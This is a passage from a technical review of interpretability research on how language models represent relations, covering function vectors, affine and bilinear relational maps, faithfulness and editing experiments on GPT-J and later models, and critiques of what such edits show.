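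*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests one reason why offsets often work poorly on whole hidden states. The state for "boat" encodes the word's meaning, but also that it is lower-case and starts with b. Restricting the vectors to a subspace that encodes meaning makes the arithmetic effective. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) is a theoretical paper on why training would produce such arithmetic.

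### Vectors that select a task

An added vector can produce the right answer without being the offset between subject and object. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, prompted models with word pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by the first word of a new pair. They recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer recognisable, and inserted one head's average output at a time to see how much it restored the right answer. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the ten most effective heads and called the result a function vector.

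With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 5.5% of questions correctly on average over six tasks. Adding the function vector after layer 9 of 28 raised this to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples.

Several findings indicate that later layers compute the answer. One vector turns each word in a pair of opposites into the other, and another takes Monday to Tuesday and Sunday to Monday, which no constant offset from word to answer can do. Adding the vector in the last third of the network has almost no effect, whereas an offset that led directly to the answer would still work there, as the vectors of Merullo and colleagues do. The effect also depends on the subject. For South Africa, the capital-city vector raised the log-probability of the first token of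 "Pretoria" by 4.7 but that of "London" by only 1.3, even though applying the unembedding to the vector itself puts "London" among the top tokens.

Todd and colleagues also built vectors that favoured the same top 100 tokens as each function vector but could otherwise differ from it. With these vectors, accuracy on opposites dropped from 48.2% to 4.8%. Accuracy on capitals dropped only from 83.2% to 58.1%, so raising the scores of capitals in general may explain part of the function vector's effect on that task. Function vectors could cause later feed-forward layers to produce the offsets, but neither study tests this.

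### What a translation cannot do

Suppose b takes every musician to their instrument. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, so

s₁ + b = s₂ + b, and therefore s₁ = s₂.

If a relation added the same vector to every subject's hidden state, two men could have the same output only if their hidden states were identical, and the model could not represent different birthplaces for them. An affine map gives them the same output if W(s₁ − s₂) = 0, so their hidden states can differ in ways that W discards. For example, if W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), it maps both (3, 1) and (3, 7) to (3, 0), and the second coordinate can encode the birthplace.

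This proof assumes that the two outputs are exactly equal, whereas a language model only has to give "trumpet" the highest score both times. A translation can manage that for some relations, but a limit remains. Write u for the unembedding vector of "trumpet" minus that of "guitar", and leave normalisation aside. The lead of "trumpet" over "guitar" after the translation is

u · (s + b) = u · s + u · b,

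and u · b is the same for every musician. So the translation can separate trumpeters from guitarists only if u · s is already higher for the trumpeters. It can lift all instruments above all cities, but it can't use information about the instrument that lies in some other direction of s. The matrix W can, by moving that information to where the unembedding reads it.

Adding one vector b fails for a symmetric relation such as "is married to" when subjects and objects use the same kind of vector. If Ann + b = Bob and Bob + b = Ann, then Ann + 2b = Ann, so b = 0 and Ann and Bob have the same vector. Todd and colleagues use this argument to rule out an offset for opposites. An affine map can represent a symmetric relation. For example, if W has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), it swaps the coordinates, taking (2, 5) to (5, 2) and back. A translation fails for longer cycles, such as the days of the week,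 for the same reason, but a rotation can represent them, as it did for Paccanaro and Hinton's digits.

Adding vectors also can't represent relations whose order matters. Adding b₁ and then b₂ gives the same result as adding b₂ and then b₁, so if "mother of" and "father of" were both translations, everyone's mother's father would be their father's mother. Multiplying by matrices can give different results in different orders.

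Affine maps cannot represent some relations either. Suppose the answer is "yes" for subjects at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and "no" for those at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Under an affine map, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" has the form w · s + c, where s is the subject's vector. This difference has the same sum over the two "yes" points as over the two "no" points, so it cannot be positive at both "yes" points and negative at both "no" points. How often real relations need more than a translation is an empirical question. Hernandez and colleagues include a translation as a baseline in their test of affine maps on 47 relations.

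### Bilinear scores and reversed facts

A model trained on "A is the parent of B" often fails to infer that B is the child of A, a failure known as the reversal curse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, connect it to how a model represents relations. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, with eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. The training text contained all 36 facts about each family for half of the families, but left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers for the rest. A model could still infer the missing facts from those about sons, daughters and spouses.

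Kim and colleagues trained 27 models from scratch, each with 12 layers and 206 million parameters. They varied the random seed and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Every model learned the training facts perfectly, but those trained with little weight decay all did badly on the missing parents. With more weight decay, some models still did badly, while others got nearly all the missing parents right.

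The researchers then compared three descriptions of how the hidden states for related people relate to each other, testing each on families they had not used to fit it. Identifying the family and the relation but ignoring the subject gives a score of one third.

- The translational probe used o = s + b, with b as the average offset between related people's states at one layer.
- The linear probe followed Hernandez and colleagues. It used an affine map, estimated from the model's own derivatives for ten examples, from the subject's state to the final state before the answer.
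- The bilinear probe gave each pair of people the score sᵀMo, where both states come from the same layer. Kim and colleagues fitted one matrix M per relation, on 1,250 people, to make the score close to 1 for true pairs and 0 for all others.

In the models that could reverse facts, the bilinear probe exceeded 95% accuracy in the middle layers, while the linear and translation probes averaged around one third or less. In the models that could not reverse facts, all three probes did poorly on average, although the linear probe worked for certain relations in a few of them. The translation probe succeeded only for "husband" and "wife". Its failure for parents and children is expected, because adding the same vector to two siblings' different vectors cannot produce the same father. A translation could have worked for siblings, since each brother in this data has exactly one sister, but the models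 did not learn one.

Kim and colleagues write that linear and translational structures "cannot capture symmetric and compositional relations". For translations this is right about symmetry, and right about composition whenever the order matters. For affine maps it is wrong. The coordinate swap is symmetric, and applying one affine map after another gives W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂, which is again affine. The bilinear score is not even a real alternative to a linear map, because

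sᵀMo = (Mᵀs) · o.

To answer a question with the probe, one multiplies the subject's vector by the matrix Mᵀ and picks the person whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. This is a linear map followed by the same kind of comparison that the unembedding makes, so the probe's success shows that a linear map can find the right relative.

The linear probe must have failed for some reason other than a lack of data, since raising the number of examples from 10 to 500 did not improve its accuracy. Unlike the bilinear matrix, which Kim and colleagues fit by regression, the probe targeted the model's final state and relied on the model's derivatives. They did not fit an ordinary affine map by regression, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the map's form from the effect of how they estimated it.

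They also tested whether the matrices obey an algebra. Since sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs, the transpose of the "husband" matrix should score wives, and it did. This adds little evidence, because every husband fact in the fitting data has a matching wife fact, so with equal regularisation their formula makes the "wife" matrix exactly the transpose of the "husband" matrix. In a test of composition, the product of the "mother" and "husband" matrices identified fathers with high accuracy in the middle layers. This is more informative because nothing in the fitting forces that result.

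Finally, Kim and colleagues edited facts by retraining one feed-forward output matrix on a single new fact, which gave a woman a different husband from the same family. They ran 50 such trials per model, and nearly all the edits succeeded, whether or not the model could reverse facts. Models that could reverse facts usually also assigned the wife and children to the new husband, while the others almost never did. Across models, the best accuracy of the bilinear probe predicted how well edits spread to these related facts, with an R² of 0.939. But the models fell largely into two groups, those that learned to reverse facts and those that did not, and any property that differs between the groups would correlate strongly with how well edits spread. The edits also spread best from layers 1 to 4, whereas the bilinear probe worked best in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has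 to be made in a layer before the structure has formed. They did not alter the structure to test whether edits would then stop spreading, and they leave open whether large models trained on ordinary text contain it.

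## A relation as one affine map: the test on 47 relations

Before Kim and colleagues trained small models only on invented families, Hernandez and colleagues had looked for affine maps in models trained on ordinary text. For each of 47 relations, they tested whether a single map, o = Ws + b, takes subjects to their objects. They calculated this map from the model's derivatives instead of training it on examples, as one would train a probe.

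### From a derivative to a map

A derivative is enough to approximate a curved function by a straight line near one point. Take f(x) = x² near x = 3, where its value is 9 and its slope is 6:

f(x) ≈ 9 + 6(x − 3) = 6x − 9.

At 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the function gives 9.61, but at 5 the line gives 21 and the function gives 25. If f were a straight line, the line computed at 3 would be exact everywhere.

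The same works for F, the function that takes the subject's vector s to the object's vector o. Its derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j says how fast coordinate i of o changes with coordinate j of s. If J is the Jacobian at one subject's vector s₀, then for nearby vectors

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀).

This is an affine map with W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀. One could compute it from Miles Davis alone and then apply it to Jimi Hendrix. Calculus doesn't guarantee that this will work, because Hendrix's vector is not close to Davis's. If it does work, F must behave roughly the same way across musicians.

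A single subject may be unusual, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight:

W = average of Jᵢ, and b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

These averages give the right W and b if F is an affine function plus deviations whose values and slopes both average to zero over subjects. For each of the eight subjects, the prompt began with the other seven as completed examples, such as "Cat Stevens plays the guitar". This makes the model more likely to continue with an instrument than with another plausible word. For most relations, the results stopped improving noticeably after about five examples.

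### Correcting the slope

The maps' output systematically changed too little from one subject to the next. For example, suppose that a guitarist's and a trumpeter's vectors lie one unit apart, and that some coordinate of o is 10 higher for the trumpeter. If the slope of F is only 4 at both vectors, the derivative predicts a rise of 4. The actual rise is 2.5 times as large because F is steeper between the two vectors. Hernandez and colleagues measured an average ratio of about 2.5 for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 for countries and their capitals.

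They corrected this by multiplying W by a constant:

LRE(s) = βWs + b.

They used one β for each language model, and for GPT-J it was 2.25. They attribute the need for this correction to layer normalisation, which discards the overall size of a vector, so a derivative can give the right direction for a change but the wrong size. Whatever the cause, an exactly affine F would have the same slope everywhere and need no correction, so a β of 2.25 shows that the model's computation is only roughly affine.

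The correction makes a large difference. With β = 0, the map gives every subject the same output, b, and its top token matched GPT-J's in 17% of cases, averaged over relations. Agreement rose to 43% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25, then fell to 52% with β = 5.

Rohweder and colleagues explain why a larger β helps by rewriting the map as the average of

F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)

over the eight examples. The average of the first term is the same for every subject, and they call it the anchor. When the anchor outweighs the second term, the map names much the same object for everyone, and raising β gives the individual subject more influence. Their formula differs slightly from the original. They adjust b whenever they change β, so that β scales only a subject's difference from the examples. Hernandez and colleagues left b alone, so their β also shifts the output for all subjects by a constant amount.

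### How one prediction is scored

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and leave normalisation aside. The unembedding vector of "trumpet" is (1, 0) and that of "guitar" is (0, 1). For Miles Davis, Ws is (2, 0). The constant b is (0, 3), which favours "guitar". The map then gives

2.25 × (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (4.5, 3),

so "trumpet" scores 4.5 and "guitar" 3. The full model also puts "trumpet" first, and the prediction counts as a match. With β = 1 the output would have been (2, 3), the map would have named the guitar, and the prediction would have counted as a miss.

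Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. The map's top token is chosen from the whole vocabulary, not only from instruments. Near misses get no credit, so if the model outputs "tuba" for the tuba player Carol Jantsch and the map outputs "trumpet", that subject counts as a miss.

### The relations and the results

Hernandez and colleagues sorted their 47 relations into four categories:

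- 26 factual relations with 9,696 examples, such as a company's headquarters or a person's mother. Most came from CounterFact and six from Wikidata.
- 8 commonsense relations with 374 examples, such as the colour of a fruit.
- 6 linguistic relations with 806 examples, such as a verb's past tense.
- 7 relations that record biases, with 213 examples, such as the gender that people associate with an occupation.

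They tested GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each model they kept only the facts it gets right, which were fewer than half of the factual examples for GPT-J. Agreeing with the model is therefore the same as being correct, at least for the first token of the object, the only token they compared. They repeated the test 24 times for each relation, each time computing the map from eight new examples and scoring it on other subjects.

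For each relation, they used the causality score to choose the layer at which to read s. This score measures how often an edit computed from the map changes the model's answer as intended. Another layer might have given higher faithfulness. For GPT-J, the chosen layers were all among the first 11 of 28.

The table gives GPT-J's results for 13 relations. The third column is the average number of facts the model got right per trial, excluding the eight examples.

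| Relation | Distinct objects in the dataset | Facts GPT-J gets right | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 60 | 98% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 61 | 95% |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 16 | 92% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 16 | 88% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 244 | 76% |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 238 | 59% |
| Landmark to continent | 5 | 798 | 56% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 276 | 41% |
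| Landmark to country | 91 | 565 | 36% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 316 | 21% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 183 | 14% |
| Person to father | 968 | 206 | 7% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 90 | 6% |

Faithfulness exceeded 60% for 22 of the 46 relations with published scores. The most striking failure is the relation between companies and their CEOs. GPT-J correctly names 69 CEOs when prompted, or about 90 when the prompt starts with examples, yet no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time at any layer they tested. They conclude that the model finds these answers in a more complicated, non-linear way. They note that the worst relations tend to have names of people or companies as objects, and suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

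The country relations provide the best evidence for the map. No two countries in the dataset share a capital, so the eight examples never include a new country's capital. The map's 88% accuracy on new countries therefore can't come from repeating answers from the examples. The samples are small, though, with only 16 countries left to test in each trial.

For other relations, the same percentage can mean much less. The score for names and their typical gender was 80%, but with only two possible answers, a random guess would be right half the time. The problem is worse for landmarks and their continents, where the map scored 56%. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) excludes this relation because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. If the share is similar among the landmarks that GPT-J gets right, always answering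 "Antarctica" would beat the map.

Almost half the relations exceeded 60% faithfulness overall, but only 7 of the 26 factual relations did, compared with 15 of the other 20. Average faithfulness was 48% for factual relations and 74% for the rest. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about factual recall than about word forms and common associations.

### What the simpler maps rule out

A high score might have an uninteresting explanation, so Hernandez and colleagues compared their map with four simpler methods. All four scored lower than the map in every category.

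The first applied the unembedding directly to s, the subject's hidden state, without a map. If this had worked, the object would already have been the top-ranked token.

The second was a translation by the average offset of the eight examples. Its lower scores indicate that the matrix W is needed. But s comes from an early or middle layer and o from the last, and the two layers may encode the same information along different directions. W could be needed partly to convert between these encodings, whatever the relation. The test is therefore harder on translations than one that compares vectors from a single layer.

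The third was a linear regression fitted to predict o from s using the same eight examples. The usual ways of fitting a regression to so few examples produce a map whose outputs are all combinations of the eight object vectors in those examples, so it has little chance of producing the vector for a ninth capital. A Jacobian is not restricted in this way, because it describes how the model would respond to a change of s in any direction. The comparison shows that Jacobians work better than regression with eight examples, but it does not show how well regression does with hundreds.

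Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give figures for that case in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. For 28 relations, they fitted maps by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, using three quarters of each relation's subject-object pairs and keeping only those that the model got right. On the remaining pairs, average faithfulness was 53% to 56% in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 20%. Regression with enough data thus performs about as well as the Jacobian maps in GPT-J, though the models and relations differ.

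For the fourth comparison, Hernandez and colleagues computed the map from the subject's starting vector, before any layer had processed it. This should have worked as well if the name alone were enough, so its lower scores are further evidence of enrichment in the early layers. One exception was the gender of a name, for which the starting vector was the best place to read s. That is plausible, because "Mary" suggests a woman without any lookup.

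The seven completed examples come before the subject and reveal the relation. The model could have used them to prepare the answer in advance, which would make the map's task easier. To check for this, Hernandez and colleagues applied the same maps to hidden states from a prompt containing only the subject, and the results were similar.

### Why the map fails in late layers

For athletes and their sports, the map works when s comes from about layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J. Its faithfulness drops sharply when s comes from later layers. Valer and colleagues also found that linearity depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma 2, surface features of the text became linear in early layers, while more abstract properties were most linear in the middle layers.

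Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a "mode switch" may explain the late drop. The hidden state at "James" in "LeBron James plays the sport of" holds information about LeBron James that later positions can use, and it is also used to predict the next word, "plays". Near the end of the network, only the prediction still matters at that position, so the model may erase that information to make room for it.

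To test this, they removed the words between subject and object. The usual prompt contains lines like "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball" and ends with "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The shortened prompt contains lines like "LeBron James basketball" and ends with "Lionel Messi". The next word after the name is now the sport itself, so erasing the sport would not help predict the next word. Faithfulness kept improving in the later layers instead of dropping, as expected from the explanation.

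But both results would also occur if the model erased nothing. In the usual prompt, s can influence the answer only through attention in layers after the one where it is read. Once the last position has picked up the sport, changing s no longer changes the answer. The Jacobian then shrinks towards zero, and the map gives every athlete nearly the same output, even if s still contains the sport. The shortened prompt ends with the name, so s feeds directly into o through the residual stream, and after the last layer the two are the same vector.

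A probe trained on late hidden states could distinguish between the two explanations, because it doesn't depend on what the remaining layers do with s. One reason to doubt the erasure is that Geva and colleagues could still read "Marvel" and "Stark" from the state for Iron Man at layer 40 of 48.

### The attribute lens

One can apply a relation's map to any hidden state and see which object it gives, a method Hernandez and colleagues call the attribute lens. Applying the unembedding directly to a hidden state shows what the model is about to write. Applying a relation's map first shows what the state implies about that relation, such as which sport a person plays. As GPT-J processed "Bill Bradley was a", the sports map gave basketball and the university map gave Princeton. The prompt mentions neither, but Bradley was a US senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton.

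The researchers then tried the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J misstate facts that it gets right without distracting text. One kind of prompt stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. The other kind stated the falsehood once and added an instruction to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 prompts of each kind. The researchers applied the lens at the last mention of the subject, "England" in this example, and checked where the true object ranked.

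| | Correct object ranked first | Correct object in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood: model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood: attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat: model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat: attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

The lens ranked the correct object first about as often as the maps do without any distraction, which is 59% of the time on average across relations. The comparison is rough because the two figures weight the relations differently, but it suggests that the false statement did little damage to the subject's hidden state. The model probably goes wrong later, at the end of the prompt, where it copies "Oslo" from the earlier text instead of using the information in the hidden state for "England".

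The lens has practical limits as a detector of falsehoods. The user must know which relation to check and have a working map for it, and no such map exists for the relation between a company and its CEO. The lens also returns an object whether or not the model encodes one, so when the lens and the model's output disagree, the cause may be a bad map rather than a suppressed truth.

### Word forms, with and without the constant

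The best-scoring relations in the table, comparatives and past tenses, are about word forms. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, asked whether such relations need the constant b. Without it, the map is a single multiplication, o = Ws, as in the original method of Paccanaro and Hinton. The factor β then has no effect, because the final normalisation removes overall scaling.

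They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. It covers inflection (such as plurals), derivation (such as "teach" to "teacher"), word meanings and general knowledge. They wrote a prompt for each relation and computed W and b in GPT-J from eight examples, as Hernandez and colleagues did. The full map worked best with β = 7, about three times the earlier value.

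| | Matrix alone, Ws | Full map, βWs + b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms | 90% | 95% |
| All other relations tested | 40% | 61% |

*Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) reports that the matrix alone scored above 80% on most of the word-form relations. The matrix also handles irregular words, turning "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women". Xia and Kalita then dropped the matrix and added only a constant vector to s. The vector alone failed for word forms but did well for many relations about meaning and general knowledge, especially those where the matrix alone did badly.

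They conclude that the matrix produces alternative forms of a word while the constant produces shifts from one concept to another. This makes sense given how much the answer has to differ from the subject. "Societies" means nearly the same as "society", so s already contains most of the information in the answer. When the subject is a country and the answer is its capital, the output must also shift from the region of country names to that of city names. This shift is similar for every country, so a constant vector can supply it.

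The exceptions fit this reading. Removing b hurt the relations that add a prefix, such as "un-". Answers to the "un-" relation start with only seven different tokens, so a constant can contribute much of what is needed to score well.

The same experiments in Llama-7b gave similar results. Xia and Kalita also tested one word-form relation and one other relation in eight further languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For the typical colours of things, the scores were 19% and 70%, and adding the constant to s without the matrix scored 45%. The contrast between the two kinds of relation holds across languages, but the matrix alone falls further behind the full map on plurals than on English word forms.

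Some of the success with word forms may be copying. The score depends only on the first token, and for a word like "righteousness" that token may be just a piece of "righteous", which the map could produce by repeating the input. Xia and Kalita checked what the matrix alone produced for three relations. All 42 of the plurals they counted were complete and correct. Among nouns ending in "-ness", 7 were complete, 35 were just the stem and 6 were wrong. They compared their maps with added vectors but not with a method that copies the subject, so it is unknown how much of the success comes from copying. They also didn't test whether edits based on the matrix change the model's output.

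### The same spread in newer models

In the original study, the relations that worked well in GPT-J mostly also worked well in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. The rank correlation with GPT-J was 0.85 for GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B, where 1 would mean an identical order. Between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, it was 0.58. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and the first LLaMA from 2023, and all three are far weaker than current models.

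Later studies found large differences between relations in other models too. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) tested Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer and has no attention. It instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. In its 2.8-billion-parameter version, 10 of the 26 factual relations exceeded 50% faithfulness, compared with 11 in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size, and, by Hernandez and colleagues' scores, 13 in GPT-J. The map did badly on relations with many different answers in both Mamba and Pythia, so the differences between relations evidently do not depend on attention.

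The 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues computed the maps for 25 factual relations in GPT-J and in two sizes of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Again the maps worked far better for some relations than for others. The study also dropped the original condition that the model must get the eight examples used to compute a map right, since examples it got wrong worked just as well.

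Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) reran the eight-example procedure in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* and report an average of 41%, compared with the original 59%. They also call their measure faithfulness, but they compare the map's answer with the true object instead of the model's answer. The two averages don't contradict each other, because under the 2025 measure a map that reproduces a wrong answer from the model counts as a failure.

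In the most recent replication, Rohweder and colleagues tested seven models, including OLMo-3-7B and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8. They used the 28 relations whose subjects are named things, such as people, countries or companies, and reported scores for each relation in OLMo-3-7B. In that model, the map scored 88% for capitals and 92% for largest cities, the same as in GPT-J. It scored much higher than in GPT-J on several relations in the middle of the range, including the country of a landmark (80% versus 36%) and company headquarters (54% versus 21%). Part of this gain may come from tuning. Rohweder and colleagues chose both the layer and β separately for each relation, using the same subjects on which they then scored the map, whereas Hernandez and colleagues fixed β once for each model. Even with this tuning, the map scored only 7% each for fathers and mothers and 5% for company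 CEOs.

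## Changing the answer by editing the subject's hidden state

As the serial-number example showed, a map can predict a network's answers for new subjects even if the network uses nothing like it. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the model uses something like their maps by inverting them. If an affine map takes s to o, its inverse gives the change in s that should make the model name a different object. They made that change inside the model and checked its answer.

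### Inverting the map

The earlier two-coordinate relation is enough to show the calculation. Its matrix W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and with b = (1, −1) it takes the subject at (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the subject at (2, 1) to (5, 0). To turn (3, 1) into (5, 0), the output has to change by (2, −1). The constant b is the same before and after, so it drops out:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o) = (2/2, −1/1) = (1, −1).

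Adding this to (1, 2) gives (2, 1), which is exactly the second subject's state.

In one GPT-J example, the researchers took o from a prompt about Miles Davis and o′ from one about the guitarist Cat Stevens. They computed Δs, added it to the hidden state at "Davis" after one chosen layer, and let the later layers run as usual. GPT-J had originally continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet in his band". After the edit, it wrote "guitar live with his band". An edit succeeds if the first token of the new object, here "guitar", becomes the most likely next token, and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

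The exact inverse works badly in practice. If the entry 1 in W were 0.01, the inverse would multiply the second coordinate by 100, and the same desired change of (2, −1) would require Δs = (1, −100). That would move the subject from (1, 2) to (2, −98), far from any real subject, where we have no reason to expect the map to describe the network. Real output differences always include some part that the map doesn't explain, and the inverse greatly amplifies this part in directions that W shrinks almost to zero.

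A low-rank pseudoinverse fixes this by inverting W only along the directions where W has a large effect. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and here they are 2 and 0.01. The low-rank pseudoinverse inverts the largest singular values and ignores the rest. Keeping only the 2 gives Δs = (1, 0), which gets the first output coordinate right and leaves the second unchanged. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and Hernandez and colleagues kept between 17 and 243 directions, depending on the relation.

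They also made the edits larger than their map implies. The corrected map is βWs + b, so its inverse should divide the change by β. They left out the division because larger edits worked better, so each edit in GPT-J is 2.25 times the implied size.

### How often the edits succeed

Edits in GPT-J succeeded 81% of the time, averaged over relations, while faithfulness averaged 59%. The edit success rate, called causality, was higher than faithfulness for 44 of the 46 relations with published scores, the exceptions being comparatives and constellations.

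| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality score |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% |
| Country to currency | 58% | 98% |
| Food to country of origin | 51% | 97% |
| City to country | 44% | 89% |
| Musician to instrument | 59% | 76% |
| Company to headquarters | 21% | 49% |
| Company to CEO | 6% | 31% |
| Star to constellation | 41% | 27% |

Hernandez and colleagues compared the edit with three cruder replacements for s:

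- The other subject's complete state s′ (Cat Stevens in place of Miles Davis). They treat this as an upper bound, since a perfect edit could do no better.
- The output state o′ from which the model decodes "guitar".
- The unembedding vector of "guitar".

For the relations they plotted, the edit's success rose and fell across layers with that of inserting s′, and differed from that of the last two methods, which write the answer into the subject's position. So the edit does more than put the word "guitar" there for attention to copy; otherwise those two methods would work as well.

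Across relations, causality and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.84. This is weaker support for the maps than it looks, because the researchers picked settings that favoured it. They chose β = 2.25 because it gave the best agreement between the two scores; with β = 1, the correlation was 0.58. They also chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximise the causality score. Choosing them to maximise faithfulness instead lowered the correlation to 0.74.

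They attribute that drop to leakage, since an edit at a deep layer can't change what attention has already carried from "Davis" to later positions. Even inserting the complete state s′ becomes less effective in deep layers, so failed edits there are weak evidence about the map. The map can therefore predict well at a layer where edits come too late to work.

### Why editing is easier than predicting

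Hernandez and colleagues take the higher causality scores as a sign that the approximation is still useful even where it doesn't capture the whole computation. That seems right, but it also means a successful edit is weaker evidence of linearity than a correct prediction.

One reason is that the edit does not depend on b. If b were wrongly estimated as (50, −1) in the two-coordinate relation, every edit would still be exact even though every predicted object would be wrong.

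Another reason an edit can succeed where the prediction fails is that it can overshoot without harm. Suppose the function is F(s) = s³, with two subjects at 1 and 3 and their objects at 1 and 27. The tangent at 1 is 3s − 2, which is too shallow to predict the second object. It gives 7, which is closer to 1 than to 27. The shallow slope also makes the edit larger. To change the first subject's object to 27, the inverse requires adding 26/3, or about 8.7, to s. This takes s to 9.7 and F to about 900, but the nearest object is still 27, so the edit counts as a success.

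Something similar may happen in GPT-J, where the measured slopes are also too shallow and the edits are made without the correction. The two scores can differ widely, as they do for the CEO relation (31% against 6%). Some directions in a company's state evidently help determine which CEO the model names, even though none of the affine maps tested gives the name.

### Directions for single concepts

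In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) instead used the inverted maps to find one direction for each pair of relation and object, such as "located in France". They applied the pseudoinverse to o − b for training prompts with the answer "France", averaged the results and scaled the average to length one. They call such a direction a linear relational concept. To classify a new city, they take the dot product of its hidden state with each country's direction and pick the country with the largest result.

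They tested the directions on the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues in GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They left out one-to-one relations such as capitals, because each object needs at least one subject for training and another for testing. They compared the directions with two other methods: a support vector machine (SVM), which is a standard linear probe, and the plain average of the hidden states for each object.

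| Source of the direction | Llama 2: accuracy | Llama 2: edit success | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Inverted map, last-layer objects | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| SVM probe | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average state | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The main version takes the object's vector from an earlier layer and averages over all of the object's tokens. The last-layer version is closer to the original maps. The advantage over the SVM in edit success was statistically significant for both models. The advantage in accuracy was significant for Llama 2 but not for GPT-J, where the SVM was ahead in two of the five random splits when every test example counted equally.

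These edit scores are not comparable with the causality scores of Hernandez and colleagues. Chanin and colleagues subtracted the old direction and added the new one at every layer, which prevents leakage from unedited states. They also counted an edit as a success if the new object became more probable than the old one, even if a third token was the most probable. Under this lenient rule, even the SVM's directions succeeded in about 70% of cases, although an SVM is trained only to separate hidden states, with no information about how later layers use them. Edit success therefore does not show that the map is the right description.

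The experiments also replicate two findings about the edits. Accuracy and edit success both peaked when the pseudoinverse kept about 200 of Llama 2's 4,096 directions. Editing worked better at earlier layers and classification worked better at later ones, even with edits at every layer.

One result puzzled the researchers. When they computed the map from a single example, the direction for "France" worked much better if the example was a city in some other country: accuracy was 69%, against 31% with a French city. The algebra suggests a reason. A map from one subject s₀ with object o₀ has b = o₀ − Ws₀. If s₀ is also the only example of its object, as is common in this dataset, the direction is

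W†(o₀ − b) = W†Ws₀,

where W† is the pseudoinverse. This is just a part of the city's own state, and nothing in it contrasts France with other countries. With a city s₁ in China, the direction becomes W†(o₀ − o₁) + W†Ws₁, which contains the difference between the two countries.

### The dormant-pathway objection

A more basic doubt about edits is that they might work by activating a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues connected this doubt with ROME but developed it for a related technique, which replaces a vector's component along a direction v with the component from another prompt. A training procedure called distributed alignment search finds a v for which this swap changes the answer as desired. Their argument has four steps.

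1. For the swap to work, the two prompts must differ along v, and changing the vector along v must affect the output.
2. Two unrelated directions can supply these properties. A disconnected direction differs between prompts, but the rest of the network ignores it. A dormant direction would affect the output, but normal prompts hardly vary along it.
3. The sum of the two directions has both properties. Swapping along the sum carries the difference from the disconnected direction into the dormant one, and the answer changes.
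4. A search that looks only at the answer can't distinguish such a v from a direction the model really uses.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 times the second plus the third, so it equals x. The first value is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1, but replace the hidden state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from a run on 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the run on 5, even though the third value, which normally carries the input, hasn't changed.

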